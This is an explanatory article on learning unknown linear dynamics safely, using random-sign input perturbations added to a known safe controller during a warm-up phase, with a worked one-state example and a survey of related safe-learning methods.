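# Random sign perturbations for safe system identification: learning unknown dynamics during a warm-up phase

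## What must be learned, and why does ordinary operation not reveal it?

Control theory studies how to steer a system that changes over time, such as a heated room or a drone, by measuring it and adjusting what goes into it. The *state*, written x, describes the system's present condition, such as how far the room's temperature is from the target. The *input*, written u, is what the controller applies, such as heating or cooling. The next state depends on the present state, the input and *noise*, written w, which covers uncontrolled disturbances like a gust of wind or an open door. The system's *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from these three. A controller is a rule for choosing u, and it uses *feedback* when it bases that choice on measurements of x.

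Engineers rarely know a system's dynamics exactly, because friction, air resistance and the heat a wall absorbs differ from one installation to the next. They use *system identification* to estimate the dynamics from records of past inputs and states. This is harder when the state must stay inside a safe region from the start, when the engineer knows least.

One way to learn under that restriction is to take a controller already known to be safe, the *baseline*, and add a small push of fixed size to each of its inputs, with the sign chosen by a coin toss. The engineer does this for some number of steps, the *warm-up*, then estimates the dynamics from the data and switches to a better controller. The random pushes are needed because the baseline alone can run forever without revealing the information needed to design a better controller.

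### A small numerical system

The simplest system that shows the problem has one state and one input:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

Here a is the fraction of the state that carries over to the next step, and b is how strongly the input acts. In the running example, a = 0.9, b = 0.5, and the safe region is |x| ≤ 1.5. The noise is uniform between -0.5 and 0.5 and independent from step to step. The learner knows the form of the equation and the distribution of the noise, but of a and b it knows only that a lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. This square of possible models is the *uncertainty set*.

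Some such prior knowledge is necessary because, as Schiffer and Janson (2024) point out in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, a learner who knows nothing about a and b cannot choose even a first input that is sure to be safe. They therefore assume both an uncertainty set and a known safe controller. In the running example, that controller is u = -x, which gives the dynamics x(t+1) = (a - b) x(t) + w(t), where a - b lies between 0.2 and 0.6 for every model in the square. From the edge of the safe region, x = 1.5, this controller brings the state to at most 0.9 before noise and at most 1.4 after it, so the state never leaves the region, whichever model is true.

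Safe is not the same as good. Let each step cost x² + u², which penalises both distance from the target and effort. Linear dynamics with a quadratic cost make up the *linear quadratic regulator* problem, a standard one in control because it has an exact solution when a and b are known and no limit on the state gets in the way. The best controller is then u = -Kx with a constant gain K. To find K, one solves

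P = 1 + a²P / (1 + b²P)

for its positive root P and sets K = abP / (1 + b²P). The long-run average cost per step is P times the variance of the noise, which here is 1/12. For a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 this gives P ≈ 2.124, K ≈ 0.624 and a cost of about 0.177 per step. The baseline, with its gain of 1, costs about 0.198, or 12% more, because it spends too much effort correcting small deviations. The optimal gain also happens to respect the safe region: from x = 1.5 it leads to 1.38 at worst. That is a convenience of the example. When the limits do interfere, Schiffer and Janson note, no closed formula for the best controller exists even with known dynamics.

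*Regret* is the total cost an algorithm incurs over T steps, minus the expected cost of a benchmark controller that knows a and b from the start. Staying with the baseline permanently adds about 0.021 to regret per step, or about 214 over 10,000 steps. Regret then grows in proportion to time, whereas an algorithm that learns should make it grow more slowly.

The usual way to turn estimates into a controller is *certainty equivalence*, which means using the parameter estimate as if it were the true parameter (Ritschel 2025, lecture course *Stochastic Adaptive Control*). In the running example, this requires separate estimates of a and b, which we put into the two formulas above to compute the K we apply.

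### What the baseline data leave open

The standard estimate is *least squares*: choose the a and b that minimise the sum, over all recorded steps, of the squared prediction error

(x(t+1) - a x(t) - b u(t))²

Under the baseline, u(t) = -x(t), so each term becomes (x(t+1) - (a - b) x(t))², which depends on a and b only through their difference. Suppose the state is 0.3 and the baseline applies -0.3. The true model predicts a next state of 0.27 - 0.15 = 0.12. A model with a = 0.95 and b = 0.55 predicts 0.285 - 0.165, which is also 0.12. The two models agree at every state the system can visit, so they produce the same trajectory for the same noise, and a longer record cannot distinguish them.

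After 10,000 steps, the baseline data give a - b with a standard error of about 0.009. This narrows the square of possible models to its diagonal, the line from (0.8, 0.4) to (1.0, 0.6), but the data cannot show which point on that line is the true model. The noise moves the state, which lets the learner estimate a - b. But the input is always the state with its sign reversed, so no step shows the effect of one without the other.

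The same failure appears in the *information matrix*, whose entries are the sums of x², u² and xu over past states x and inputs u. Least squares has a unique answer only if the determinant of this matrix, (sum of x²)(sum of u²) - (sum of xu)², is above zero. With u = -x, all three sums have the same size, so the determinant is zero. The data then give no information about changes that raise a and b by the same amount.

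Software can hide this. Schiffer and Janson, like many others, use a regularised version of least squares, which adds a small penalty on a² + b² and so always returns a single answer. On a long record of baseline data that answer would be close to a = 0.2 and b = -0.2. The difference is right and everything else is wrong, down to the direction in which the input acts. (Their own algorithms do not run into this, because they apply the estimate to data from a warm-up with pushes.)

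Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, treat nearly the same one-state system under proportional feedback and show that all the parameter pairs on a line fit the data equally well. Knowing the controller's gain does not help, they add, but knowing a in advance would, since b would then follow from the difference. They also credit Bohlin with the observation that, under linear, noise-free feedback that never changes, it is impossible to tell from the data afterwards whether the experiment was informative. In the running example, the wrong model (0.95, 0.55) leaves exactly the same prediction errors as the true one, so inspecting the errors would not reveal the mistake. The learner therefore has to design the experiment in advance to be informative.

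The table shows how much the ambiguity matters. For each of four models on the diagonal, it gives the cost of controlling the true system with the gain that certainty equivalence would choose for that model.

| Model (a, b) | Gain K chosen | Average cost per step on the true system |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.40) | 0.476 | 0.1820 |
| (0.90, 0.50), the truth | 0.624 | 0.1770 |
| (0.95, 0.55) | 0.688 | 0.1777 |
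| (1.00, 0.60) | 0.744 | 0.1795 |

In this example, even the worst guess has a control cost less than 3% above the optimum, and every guess beats the baseline. But regret from a fixed wrong guess grows in proportion to time, up to about 50 over 10,000 steps, and more baseline data would not correct the guess. Safety is a more serious concern. If the true parameters were (1.0, 0.6) and the learner settled on (0.8, 0.4), which fits the baseline data equally well, the resulting gain of 0.476 would let a long run of noise in one direction carry the state to 1.75, outside the safe region. Such runs are rare, but a safety guarantee has to cover them.

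Switching the controller off for a while would stop the input from depending on the state. With u = 0 the next state is a x + w, which reveals a, and the baseline data then give b. But without control the state in the running example has a standard deviation of 0.66 and would cross 1.5 from time to time. Switching off the controller is often impractical on real systems too. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) lists unstable systems, where an experiment without feedback is practically impossible, and systems that would be damaged if the feedback were turned off. The most common reason is probably that the data come from normal operation with the controller running, as in production plants, heating systems and water treatment.

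The failure depends on the feedback being so simple. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a linear system to be identifiable under fixed, noise-free linear feedback with no outside signal. Some controllers meet these conditions, but the one in the running example, a purely proportional controller on a one-state system, does not.

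### Excitation from outside the loop

Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, gives two remedies. One is to alternate between controllers with different gains. Running u = -x for part of the time and u = -0.8x for the rest would reveal a - b and a - 0.8b, which can be solved for a and b. The other is to add a signal from outside the feedback loop, and the random pushes are one such signal.

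Such a signal must keep varying in enough different ways, a property called *persistent excitation*. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) gives a standard definition, which uses the n-by-n matrix formed by multiplying a column vector of the signal's last n values by its own transpose. The signal is persistently exciting of order n if the average of this matrix is positive definite. This means that no weighted sum of n consecutive values is always zero unless all the weights are zero. A constant signal reaches only order 1, because the difference between two consecutive values is always zero. A signal that alternates between plus and minus a fixed value also reaches only order 1, because the sum of two consecutive values is always zero. Independent coin tosses between +δ and −δ give an average matrix of δ² times the identity for every n, so they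 are persistently exciting of every order. The order needed is low for a one-state system and higher for models with a longer memory.

The baseline's own input, u = -x, also satisfies the definition of persistent excitation at every order, because fresh noise enters the state at each step. But it provides too little information, since it only repeats what the state already shows. The variation must therefore be independent of the state as well as persistent. Gustavsson and colleagues prove more generally that a linear system is identifiable under any linear feedback if it has as many independent, persistently exciting outside signals as inputs. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* extends this to bounded signals that take only a few discrete values, such as random signs. In the models it studies, where the output depends on past outputs, inputs and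 noise, such a signal makes closed-loop data informative if its order of excitation is high enough.

In the running example the warm-up is one line:

u(t) = -x(t) + δ φ(t)

where φ(t) is the *random sign*, +1 or -1 with probability one half each and drawn afresh at every step, and δ is the *amplitude*. Statisticians know φ as a Rademacher variable. The next state is now (a - b) x(t) + b δ φ(t) + w(t), so b appears by itself, multiplied by a number that the learner chose and recorded. The amplitude has to be small enough for the baseline's distance from the edge of the safe region to absorb it.

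With δ = 0.1, a positive push raises the next state by 0.05 in the true model and by 0.055 in the rival (0.95, 0.55). The learner has to detect this difference of 0.005 under noise of up to 0.5 in either direction, so it needs many repetitions to average out the noise.

### Where the method comes from

System identification has long used two-valued signals. Ritschel's course lists the pseudorandom binary sequence, a reproducible string of two levels that resembles coin tossing, among the signals that one can add to a working controller's input. Fitting the disturbance to what the process can tolerate is also an old idea. Gustavsson and colleagues analysed a first-order system with a cap on its output variance and drew a rule of thumb, which is to use feedback to hold the output as steady as possible, then add an outside perturbation until the variance reaches the cap. The safe warm-up follows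 much the same plan under a stricter limit, because a safe region rules out the occasional large excursions that a variance cap allows.

Feldbaum (1960) introduced the wider theory, dual control, in *Dual control theory. I*. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) summarises him as saying that a controller of an uncertain process must both direct the state towards the objective and probe the process to improve later control. These tasks conflict because larger signals improve estimation but worsen control. In principle, one could compute the best compromise by treating the controller's uncertainty as part of the state and planning ahead. In practice, the computation is intractable, as Wittenmark (2002) explains in *Adaptive dual control*, so engineers approximate it, often by adding some form of probing to a cautious controller.

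Caution alone can increase a controller's uncertainty. Ritschel describes the *turn-off phenomenon*, in which a controller with an uncertain estimate of b applies smaller inputs. These carry less information about b, so the uncertainty grows and the inputs shrink further. Adding a perturbation to the input is a standard remedy.

The form of random-sign warm-up discussed here comes from two papers by Schiffer and Janson. By their account, Dean and colleagues had already found a way to inject noise safely into a constrained linear system in 2019. The 2024 paper's most general algorithm runs the safe controller with random-sign pushes of size 1/log T for the first T^(2/3) of its T steps. It then estimates a and b by regularised least squares and continues by certainty equivalence, adjusting any input that would be unsafe under a model still within the estimated error. The second part (2025),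 also titled *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, keeps the same pushes but shortens the warm-up to √T steps. For T = 10,000, the pushes are about 0.11 in size, and the warm-up lasts 464 steps in the earlier algorithm and 100 in the later one.

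## How are the random perturbations kept inside the safe region?

A push is safe if the next state stays inside the limits even with the worst-case current state, noise and model. In the running example, one line of arithmetic is enough to check this.

Suppose first that the learner knows that a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. The worst starting point is the edge of the safe region, x = 1.5. From there, the baseline brings the state to 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, a push of size δ adds at most 0.5δ, and the noise adds at most 0.5. The total, 0.6 + 0.5δ + 0.5, must not exceed 1.5, so δ can be at most 0.8. By symmetry, the same limit holds at x = -1.5.

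A learner who knows only the square of possible models needs the inequality to hold for all of them:

1.5(a - b) + bδ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5

For a given δ, the left side is linear in a and b, so it is largest at a corner of the square, and the learner only has to check the four corners.

| Model (a, b) | State after one baseline step from 1.5, without noise | Largest safe δ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.6 | 1.00 |
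| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.3 | 1.17 |
| (1.0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| (1.0, 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| (0.9, 0.5), the truth | 0.6 | 0.80 |

The learner therefore has to keep δ at or below 0.25. The worst corner is one where the input is weakest, even though a push moves the state least there, because the baseline acts through the same b and its lost strength matters more than the smaller push. Not knowing the dynamics reduces the permitted amplitude to less than a third of what it would otherwise be. In the true system, the largest safe push moves the state by 0.125 instead of 0.4, while the noise can be as large as 0.5.

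Running the baseline alone for a while can recover some of this loss. Baseline data reveal the difference a - b, which determines how far the baseline pulls the state back. After 10,000 steps, the data nearly rule out the corner (1.0, 0.4), where the difference is 0.6. Even with an allowance of three standard errors, the permitted amplitude rises to about 0.6. The guarantee is then no longer certain, because it relies on an estimate.

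A limit on the input can also restrict the amplitude of the perturbations. At the edge of the safe region, the baseline already applies an input of size 1.5, so if the heater or motor could deliver no more than 1.6, the amplitude could not exceed 0.1.

### The assumption behind the warm-up

Schiffer and Janson state the same requirement in general form. They place a lower limit D_L and an upper limit D_U on the expected next state, a x + b u, which is the next state before noise. In the running example these limits are -1.0 and 1.0, which leaves 0.5 for the noise on each side. They then assume that the learner has a baseline controller C for which

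D_L + b/log T ≤ a x + b C(x) ≤ D_U - b/log T

at every state x that the system could plausibly reach, where a and b are the true parameters and T is the length of the whole run. The baseline must therefore keep the expected next state at least b/log T inside each limit. A push of size 1/log T moves the state by exactly that distance, so it can use up the margin but not exceed it.

The proof that the warm-up is safe is by induction. The state starts at 0, where the assumption makes the first input safe. If the input at some step is safe, the expected next state is within the limits, and the actual next state is that value plus noise. Except with probability 2/T⁴, the noise is small enough that the assumption covers the resulting state. The baseline then places the following expected state at least b/log T inside the limits. The push moves it by b/log T in one direction or the other, so it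 stays within the limits and the next input is also safe.

Schiffer and Janson bound the chance that this ever happens using the *union bound*, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events occurring is at most the sum of their probabilities. Over a warm-up of T^(2/3) steps, the sum is about 2T^(2/3)/T⁴, or about 10⁻¹³ for T = 10,000. If the noise has a strict bound, as in the running example, and the assumption covers every state within that bound, the exception never occurs and the warm-up is certain to be safe.

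The assumption concerns the true a and b, which the learner does not know, so the learner has to verify it for every model in the uncertainty set, as in the table above. The running example satisfies the assumption when T is at least 55, because 1/log T is then below the limit of 0.25.

As T grows, the required margin shrinks towards zero, and the assumption requires little more than knowing some safe controller. But the margin shrinks very slowly, since 1/log T is still 0.07 at a million steps. The assumption is restrictive for a short run or a baseline that works close to the limits.

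For bounded noise, Schiffer and Janson also work out how small the uncertainty set must be for such a baseline to exist. Their construction picks any model (a', b') from the set and uses u = -(a'/b')x, which would bring the state to exactly zero before noise if that model were right. If it is wrong, the state misses zero by an amount that grows with the size of the set. When the limits are symmetric, at -D and D, the construction works if the longest side of the set is at most

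(D - b_max/log T) / ((1 + a_max/b_min)(D + w_max))

where w_max is the bound on the noise. For the running example with T = 10,000 this comes to 0.178. The sides of the square are 0.2, so it narrowly fails, and for some choices of model the construction really is unsafe. Picking (1.0, 0.4) gives u = -2.5x, and if the truth is (0.8, 0.6), this controller sends the state from 1.5 to -1.05 before noise, past the limit of -1.0.

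Picking the centre of the square, (0.9, 0.5), gives the controller u = -1.8x, which brings the state to within 0.42 of zero under every model in the square. This leaves room for pushes of up to 0.97, almost four times what u = -x allows. The margin therefore depends on the choice of baseline as well as on the system, and a stronger baseline can allow larger pushes. Even without pushes, however, u = -1.8x has a cost of 0.353 per step on the true system, compared with 0.198 for u = -x.

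### Noise without a bound

Engineers often model noise as Gaussian, which means it has no maximum size. The next state then has some chance of landing outside any finite region, whatever the input, so no controller can guarantee that it stays inside. Schiffer and Janson therefore constrain the expected next state, which a suitable input can keep within its limits.

To extend this to the actual state, one chooses an acceptable probability p that it ever leaves the safe region during the run. By the union bound, allowing a probability of p/T at each of the T steps is enough, with half for each edge. The limit on the expected state is then the edge of the safe region minus the level that the noise in a single step exceeds with probability p/(2T).

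Suppose the running example used Gaussian noise with the same variance as the uniform noise, and the engineer accepted a 1% chance of leaving the safe region in 10,000 steps. The allowance for noise would then be 4.89 standard deviations, or 1.41, so the expected next state would have to stay within 0.09 of zero instead of within 1.0. The baseline cannot do this, because it brings a state of 0.5 only to 0.2. The engineer would need a wider safe region, or a stronger baseline and better knowledge of the dynamics.

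The assumption on the baseline must also hold well outside the limits, up to 8.2 standard deviations beyond them for Gaussian noise and T = 10,000. How much protection a limit on the expected state gives depends on where the engineer sets it, because a drone whose expected position is safe can still hit a wall in a strong gust. When the noise is bounded, a limit on the expected state also limits the actual state, so an expected state within 1.0 guarantees an actual state within 1.5.

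### Treating pushes as extra noise

With several states and inputs, a and b become matrices A and B. Checking safety is harder, because a push can affect one state variable now and another several steps later. Dean, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, solve this by designing the baseline to account for the pushes. They assume that the learner starts with rough estimates of A and B, and that the noise and the estimation errors have known bounds. Linear inequalities limit both the states and the inputs.

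Their tool is *system level synthesis*, which describes a controlled system by how strongly each past noise value affects the present state and input. In the running example under the baseline, the state is

x(t) = w(t-1) + 0.4 w(t-2) + 0.16 w(t-3) + ...

The weights add up to 1/0.6, so noise of at most 0.5 can move a state that started at zero no further than 0.83. A safety limit on the state therefore becomes a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Choosing the weights directly, instead of a feedback gain K, makes the problem convex, so standard software can solve it if only a finite number of weights are kept. The same limits written in terms of K involve high powers of A + BK and are not convex, which makes the best K hard to find. A linear equation links the weights to A and B and ensures that some controller can produce them.

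The pushes then act as additional noise. If the input is the controller's output plus a push η, the state receives Bη + w at each step, and the controller must be designed to tolerate noise of that combined size. For the running example with known dynamics, this requires (0.5 + 0.5δ)/0.6 ≤ 1.5, so δ ≤ 0.8, the same answer as before. The push can have any bounded distribution with mean zero, including random signs.

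Model errors also act as noise. A wrong model mispredicts the next state by an amount that depends on the present state and input, which depend on past noise, including earlier mispredictions. If each pass around this loop multiplies the noise by at most τ, where τ is less than 1, and the system starts at zero, then the total noise is at most 1/(1 - τ) times the original. In the running example, if the estimate is the centre of the square, a and b are each off by at most 0.1. The baseline's input is as large as the state, so the misprediction is at most 0.2|x|. Multiplying 0.2 by the sum of the weights, 1/0.6, gives τ = 1/3, so the design must allow for noise 1.5 times its real size.

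With b possibly as large as 0.6, the condition becomes

1.5 × (0.5 + 0.6δ)/0.6 ≤ 1.5

and δ can be at most 0.17. The corner-by-corner check allowed 0.25. The difference arises because this calculation combines the strongest possible push, from b = 0.6, with the weakest possible baseline, from a = 1.0 and b = 0.4, although no single model has both. Some such pessimism is the price of a method that works for large systems, where checking every corner would take too long.

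Model predictive control designs, which repeatedly plan a few steps ahead, often bound the prediction error by its value at the largest state and input the limits allow. Dean and colleagues point out that this bound, counterintuitively, gets worse as the safe region grows. Their own bound does not depend on the safe region, but it gets worse when the system starts far from zero.

The engineer chooses a size for the pushes, solves the design problem with the enlarged noise, and runs the resulting controller with pushes. The engineer then estimates A and B by least squares and designs a new controller from the better estimates. If the first design problem has a solution, that solution certifies that the experiment is safe. If not, the engineer can try smaller pushes.

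Dean and colleagues simulated this on a double integrator, a simple model of a moving object in which the input changes the velocity and the velocity changes the position. They required both state variables to stay between -8 and 8 and the input between -4 and 4, with noise of at most 0.1 and initial error bounds of 0.1 on A and B. The design tolerated pushes of up to 0.5, five times the noise bound. Over 400 trials, the estimation errors fell as data accumulated. When the error bound was down to 0.001 and the pushes were switched off, the controller could safely start from states closer to the limits. The largest push for which a safe design existed grew as the safe region widened and as the model errors shrank, the same pattern as the limits of 0.25 and 0.8 in the running example. The simulated dynamics are exactly linear and the noise bound is exactly right, so the simulation is a test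 of the computation and doesn't show how often a real plant meets the assumptions.

### Changing the controller during the run

Dean and colleagues keep one controller until the learning phase ends. Li, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, improve the controller repeatedly during a single run, without resetting the system. But switching between two safe controllers can itself be unsafe, because the state after the switch still carries the effects of the old controller's inputs, which the new controller's safety check did not cover. This problem can arise in systems with more state variables or with controllers that use past data. It does not arise in the running example, because any safe constant gain there keeps the state inside the safe region wherever in that region it starts.

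Li and colleagues' controller sets the input to a weighted sum of the last H noise values, plus a random push of bounded size. It cannot observe the noise directly, so it estimates each value as the difference between the observed and predicted states, clipped to the known noise range. To keep the state within its limits, the method tightens those limits by the sum of four allowances. The first covers model error and is proportional to the radius of the current uncertainty set. The second covers the random pushes and is proportional to their size. The third covers noise from more than H steps ago and falls exponentially with H. The fourth covers changes of controller and is proportional to the largest change permitted in one step. The limits on the input need an allowance only for the pushes.

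To change controllers, the algorithm first finds an intermediate controller that is safe under both the old and the new uncertainty sets. It moves to this controller in small steps, using the smaller of the two perturbation sizes, and then moves to the new controller, also in small steps. The intermediate controller is needed because the new uncertainty set may not lie inside the old one. More data make the set smaller but also move the least-squares estimate at its centre. Keeping only the models that belong to every set so far would avoid this problem, but the number of constraints would grow with each update.

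Each round of the algorithm has a phase with random perturbations, a model update, and a phase without perturbations. Li and colleagues prove that a safe controller exists in every round if the first design problem has a solution with some margin and the allowances do not grow afterwards. If the initial uncertainty is too large for this, they suggest exploring with a known safe controller first.

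Li and colleagues prove their results as theorems, and their allowances come from worst-case inequalities that multiply several constants together. These allowances are probably much larger than most systems need, and Li and colleagues suggest reducing them to improve practical performance.

### Starting from one safe action

In *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017) assume only a single fixed action that is safe when applied continuously, with no prior uncertainty set or feedback controller. They wanted to cool Google's data centres, where setting the fans and the water flow very high keeps the air cool enough but is expensive.

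The method uses existing data to compute a least-squares estimate and a radius around it that contains the true model with high probability. It then takes a ball of actions around the fixed action and computes the highest predicted temperature at each step, including a multiple of the standard deviation to account for noise, over all models within the radius and all sequences of actions from the ball. If this worst case stays below the limit at every step, the learner can apply actions from the ball in any order, for example random signs around the fixed action. The method gradually enlarges the ball to find how large it can be while meeting this condition.

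The calculation has to cover the whole sequence, because an action that is safe now can make a later violation unavoidable. Lu and colleagues give a noise-free example with two state variables. The first must not exceed 1, and at each step it becomes half its old value plus the old value of the second. If the state starts at (0.5, 0) and an action sets the second variable to 1, the next state is (0.25, 1), which is safe. But whatever the learner does next, the first variable then becomes 0.125 + 1 = 1.125, which exceeds the limit.

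A fixed action cannot react to noise, so this method only suits systems that settle down by themselves. It does not suit the running example, because noise would accumulate without limit under any fixed action if a were 1.0, and the state would occasionally leave the safe region even at the true value of 0.9. A data centre with its fans at full speed is a better fit.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on a simplified simulation of data-centre cooling and found that computing the safe region properly let the learner explore safely with less data. This result supports growing the ball, but the simulated system was linear with Gaussian noise, as the method assumes.

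### What each guarantee covers

These methods all use the word "safe", but they promise different things.

| Method | Noise | Starting knowledge | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiffer and Janson, warm-up | May be unbounded, with thin tails | Uncertainty set and a baseline with margin | The expected state stays within its limits, with probability close to 1 |
| Dean and colleagues | Bounded | Estimates with error bounds | States and inputs stay within their limits for every possible noise sequence |
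| Li and colleagues | Bounded | Uncertainty set and a strictly safe linear controller | Inputs always stay within their limits; states do with probability at least 1 - p |
| Lu and colleagues | Gaussian | One safe fixed action | States stay within their limits for T steps, with probability at least 1 - γ |

The guarantee of Dean and colleagues is *robust*, meaning that it holds for every sequence of noise values within the assumed bound. It depends on the bounds being correct, so it no longer applies if a gust exceeds the assumed maximum. Once the learner redesigns the controller from new data, the error bounds are statistical and have a small probability of being wrong, so the guarantee for the new controller holds only with high probability.

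Li and colleagues account for the perturbations in their safety guarantee from the start. A state can leave its limits only if the true model falls outside one of the successive uncertainty sets, which happens with probability at most p over the whole run. Even then, the inputs stay within their limits because the controller clips its noise estimates and the perturbation has a fixed maximum size.

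Lu and colleagues use *chance constraints*, which limit the probability of a violation at each step. To keep the probability of any violation over T steps to at most γ, they require each step to be safe with probability at least 1 - γ/T and apply the union bound. This bound tends to be too cautious because successive states resemble each other. For example, it treats ten consecutive minutes of overly warm air as ten separate risks instead of one.

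The probability also applies only to a single run. Lu and colleagues warn that the risk grows when the learner repeats the experiment. If each run has a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in a hundred independent runs is 63%.

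## Why do random signs reveal the unknown dynamics?

In the running example, even the largest safe push, 0.25, moves the next state much less than the noise can, so a single push reveals almost nothing. But a coin toss decides the sign of each push, independently of the present state and the noise. Over many steps, the present states and the noise therefore average out to the same value for positive pushes as for negative ones, so any difference in the average next state comes from the pushes.

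This gives a simple way to estimate b. The next state averages 0.125 after a positive push and -0.125 after a negative one. The difference is 2δb, so dividing it by 2δ gives b. Medical trials use the same logic when a coin toss decides which patients receive a drug. After 1,000 steps, the estimate of b has a standard error of 0.040. Least squares lowers the standard error to 0.037 by also removing the part of the next state that the present state predicts.

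### The determinant as a sum of areas

An algebraic identity turns the determinant of the information matrix, which has to be above zero for least squares to work, into a sum over all pairs of steps i and j, with i earlier than j:

(sum of x²)(sum of u²) - (sum of xu)² = sum over pairs of (u_i x_j - u_j x_i)²

If we plot each step as a point (x, u), the quantity in brackets is, up to sign, the area of the parallelogram that two of these points form with the origin. Under u = -Kx, all the points lie on one line through the origin, so every parallelogram has zero area. In symbols, u_i x_j - u_j x_i = -K x_i x_j + K x_j x_i = 0.

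Suppose the state is 0.3 at one step and -0.4 at a later one. The baseline applies -0.3 and 0.4, and the area is (-0.3)(-0.4) - (0.4)(0.3) = 0. With a positive push of 0.25 at both steps, the inputs become -0.05 and 0.65, and the bracket is 0.02 - 0.195 = -0.175. In general, the pushes turn it into

u_i x_j - u_j x_i = δ(φ_i x_j - φ_j x_i)

The gain K has dropped out, so only the pushes contribute.

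Just before the toss at step j, both states and the earlier sign are settled, and only φ_j is random. The bracket therefore has variance δ² x_i². The average of a squared quantity is at least its variance, so each pair adds at least δ² x_i² to the determinant on average. For a linear baseline, the average is δ²(x_i² + x_j²). A warm-up of N steps has about N²/2 pairs, so the determinant is about N²δ²v, where v is the variance of the state. With δ = 0.25 and N = 1,000, v is about 0.118 and the determinant is about 7,400.

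The factor v shows that the state has to move too. If the state stayed at zero, the pushes could reveal b, but nothing would reveal a. In the running example, the noise keeps the state moving.

The argument also works for a nonlinear baseline. If C(x) is the baseline's input at state x, the bracket becomes u_i x_j - C(x_j) x_i - δφ_j x_i. C(x_j) is fixed before the toss, so the variance is still δ² x_i². Some nonlinear controllers make a few of the areas nonzero without any pushes. Schiffer and Janson use this in their 2025 paper, where the safety limits make the controller nonlinear.

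### How accurate the estimates are

During the warm-up, the next state is (a - b) x(t) + b δφ(t) + w(t). Here x(t) and δφ(t) are uncorrelated, so least squares in effect estimates their coefficients separately. Each coefficient has a variance equal to the noise variance σ² divided by N times the average square of the quantity it multiplies. For large N this gives

- variance of b: σ²/(Nδ²)
- variance of a - b: σ²/(Nv)
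- variance of a: (σ²/N)(1/δ² + 1/v)

The last is the sum of the other two because a = (a - b) + b and the errors in estimating a - b and b are uncorrelated. With σ² = 1/12, the standard errors after 1,000 steps are as follows.

| Amplitude δ | Standard error of a - b | Standard error of b | Standard error of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline alone) | 0.029 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.096 |
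| 0.25 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.045 |

The pushes mainly add information along the diagonal of the square of possible models. If a model's a and b are both too high by h, its prediction is off by h(x + u). The baseline alone keeps x + u at zero, which hides this error, but the pushes make x + u equal to δφ, which is never zero. They barely improve the estimate of a - b, which the feedback reveals anyway.

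The table also shows that learning b this way is slow. The learner knew from the start that b was within 0.1 of 0.5. After 1,000 steps at the largest safe amplitude, a 95% confidence interval for b still extends about 0.07 either side of the estimate. At δ = 0.1, the interval is wider than the range the learner started with. Halving the error takes four times as many steps or pushes twice as large, and the safety limits rule out the larger pushes.

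The pushes also keep the error from the penalty in regularised least squares small. With pushes of 0.25 and a penalty weight of 1, the penalty pulls the estimate of b towards zero by about 0.02 after 1,000 steps and 0.002 after 10,000.

### An error bound that allows for feedback

To switch safely to a new controller, the learner needs a bound on the error that holds with very high probability, whereas standard errors describe typical accuracy. Textbook bounds for regression often assume that the regression inputs are fixed in advance, but here each state contains past noise and each control input depends on the state. Schiffer and Janson therefore use a result of Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011) that holds for any controller.

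Ignoring the penalty, the estimation error is the inverse of the information matrix multiplied by the sum of z(t)w(t) over all steps, where z(t) is the pair (x(t), u(t)). This sum behaves like a gambler's running total in a fair game, where w(t) is a fair bet and z(t) is the stake. The stake may depend on all earlier outcomes but not on the present one. Such a total usually grows no faster than the square root of the sum of the squared stakes, which the information matrix measures. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári bound the total relative to the information matrix computed from the same data, so their bound is called *self-normalised*.

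Write V₁₁ for the sum of x², V₂₂ for the sum of u² and V₁₂ for the sum of xu, with the penalty weight added to the first two. Let e_a and e_b be the errors in a and b. The bound is

V₁₁e_a² + 2V₁₂e_a e_b + V₂₂e_b² ≤ B²

With probability close to 1, the inequality holds at every step of the run. B depends on the spread of the noise and grows only like the square root of log T. The errors that satisfy the inequality fill an ellipse, which is narrow in directions where the data are informative. Under the baseline alone, the ellipse is long along the diagonal and never gets shorter, because only the penalty limits it there.

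To bound the error in a alone, Schiffer and Janson choose the e_b that makes the left side as small as possible. This leaves

e_a² ≤ B² V₂₂ / (V₁₁V₂₂ - V₁₂²)

and the same steps for b put V₁₁ on top. The numerator grows in proportion to N and the determinant in proportion to N², so the error falls like 1/√N, apart from logarithms. The bound remains valid if V includes only some of the steps. Schiffer and Janson use this to count the warm-up steps alone, so the accuracy gained there carries over to the rest of the run, whatever the later controllers do.

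The learner can compute this limit from the data. In the running example, after 1,000 steps with δ = 0.25 and a penalty of weight 1, the limit is about 0.52, more than ten times the standard error of a. This is still far less precise than the original square of possible models, which extends 0.1 either side of its centre. The limit falls to 0.1 after about 38,000 steps.

### How far the proof reaches

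To prove in advance that the limit will become small, Schiffer and Janson have to show that the determinant is large with high probability. A large average does not guarantee this, because a sum that is almost always tiny can still have a large average if it is enormous on rare occasions.

Schiffer and Janson group the pairs by their later step and write X_j for the sum of the squared areas that step j forms with all earlier steps. Their algorithm sets δ to 1/log T, where log is the natural logarithm, so the average of X_j is roughly the sum of the earlier x² divided by log²T. Because the noise has a bounded density, the state cannot spend much of its time very close to zero. From this, they derive that the sum of the earlier x² is at least j/(2 log²T) once j exceeds log⁸T. They halve the resulting bound on the average of X_j for technical reasons, which leaves it at j/(4 log⁴T).

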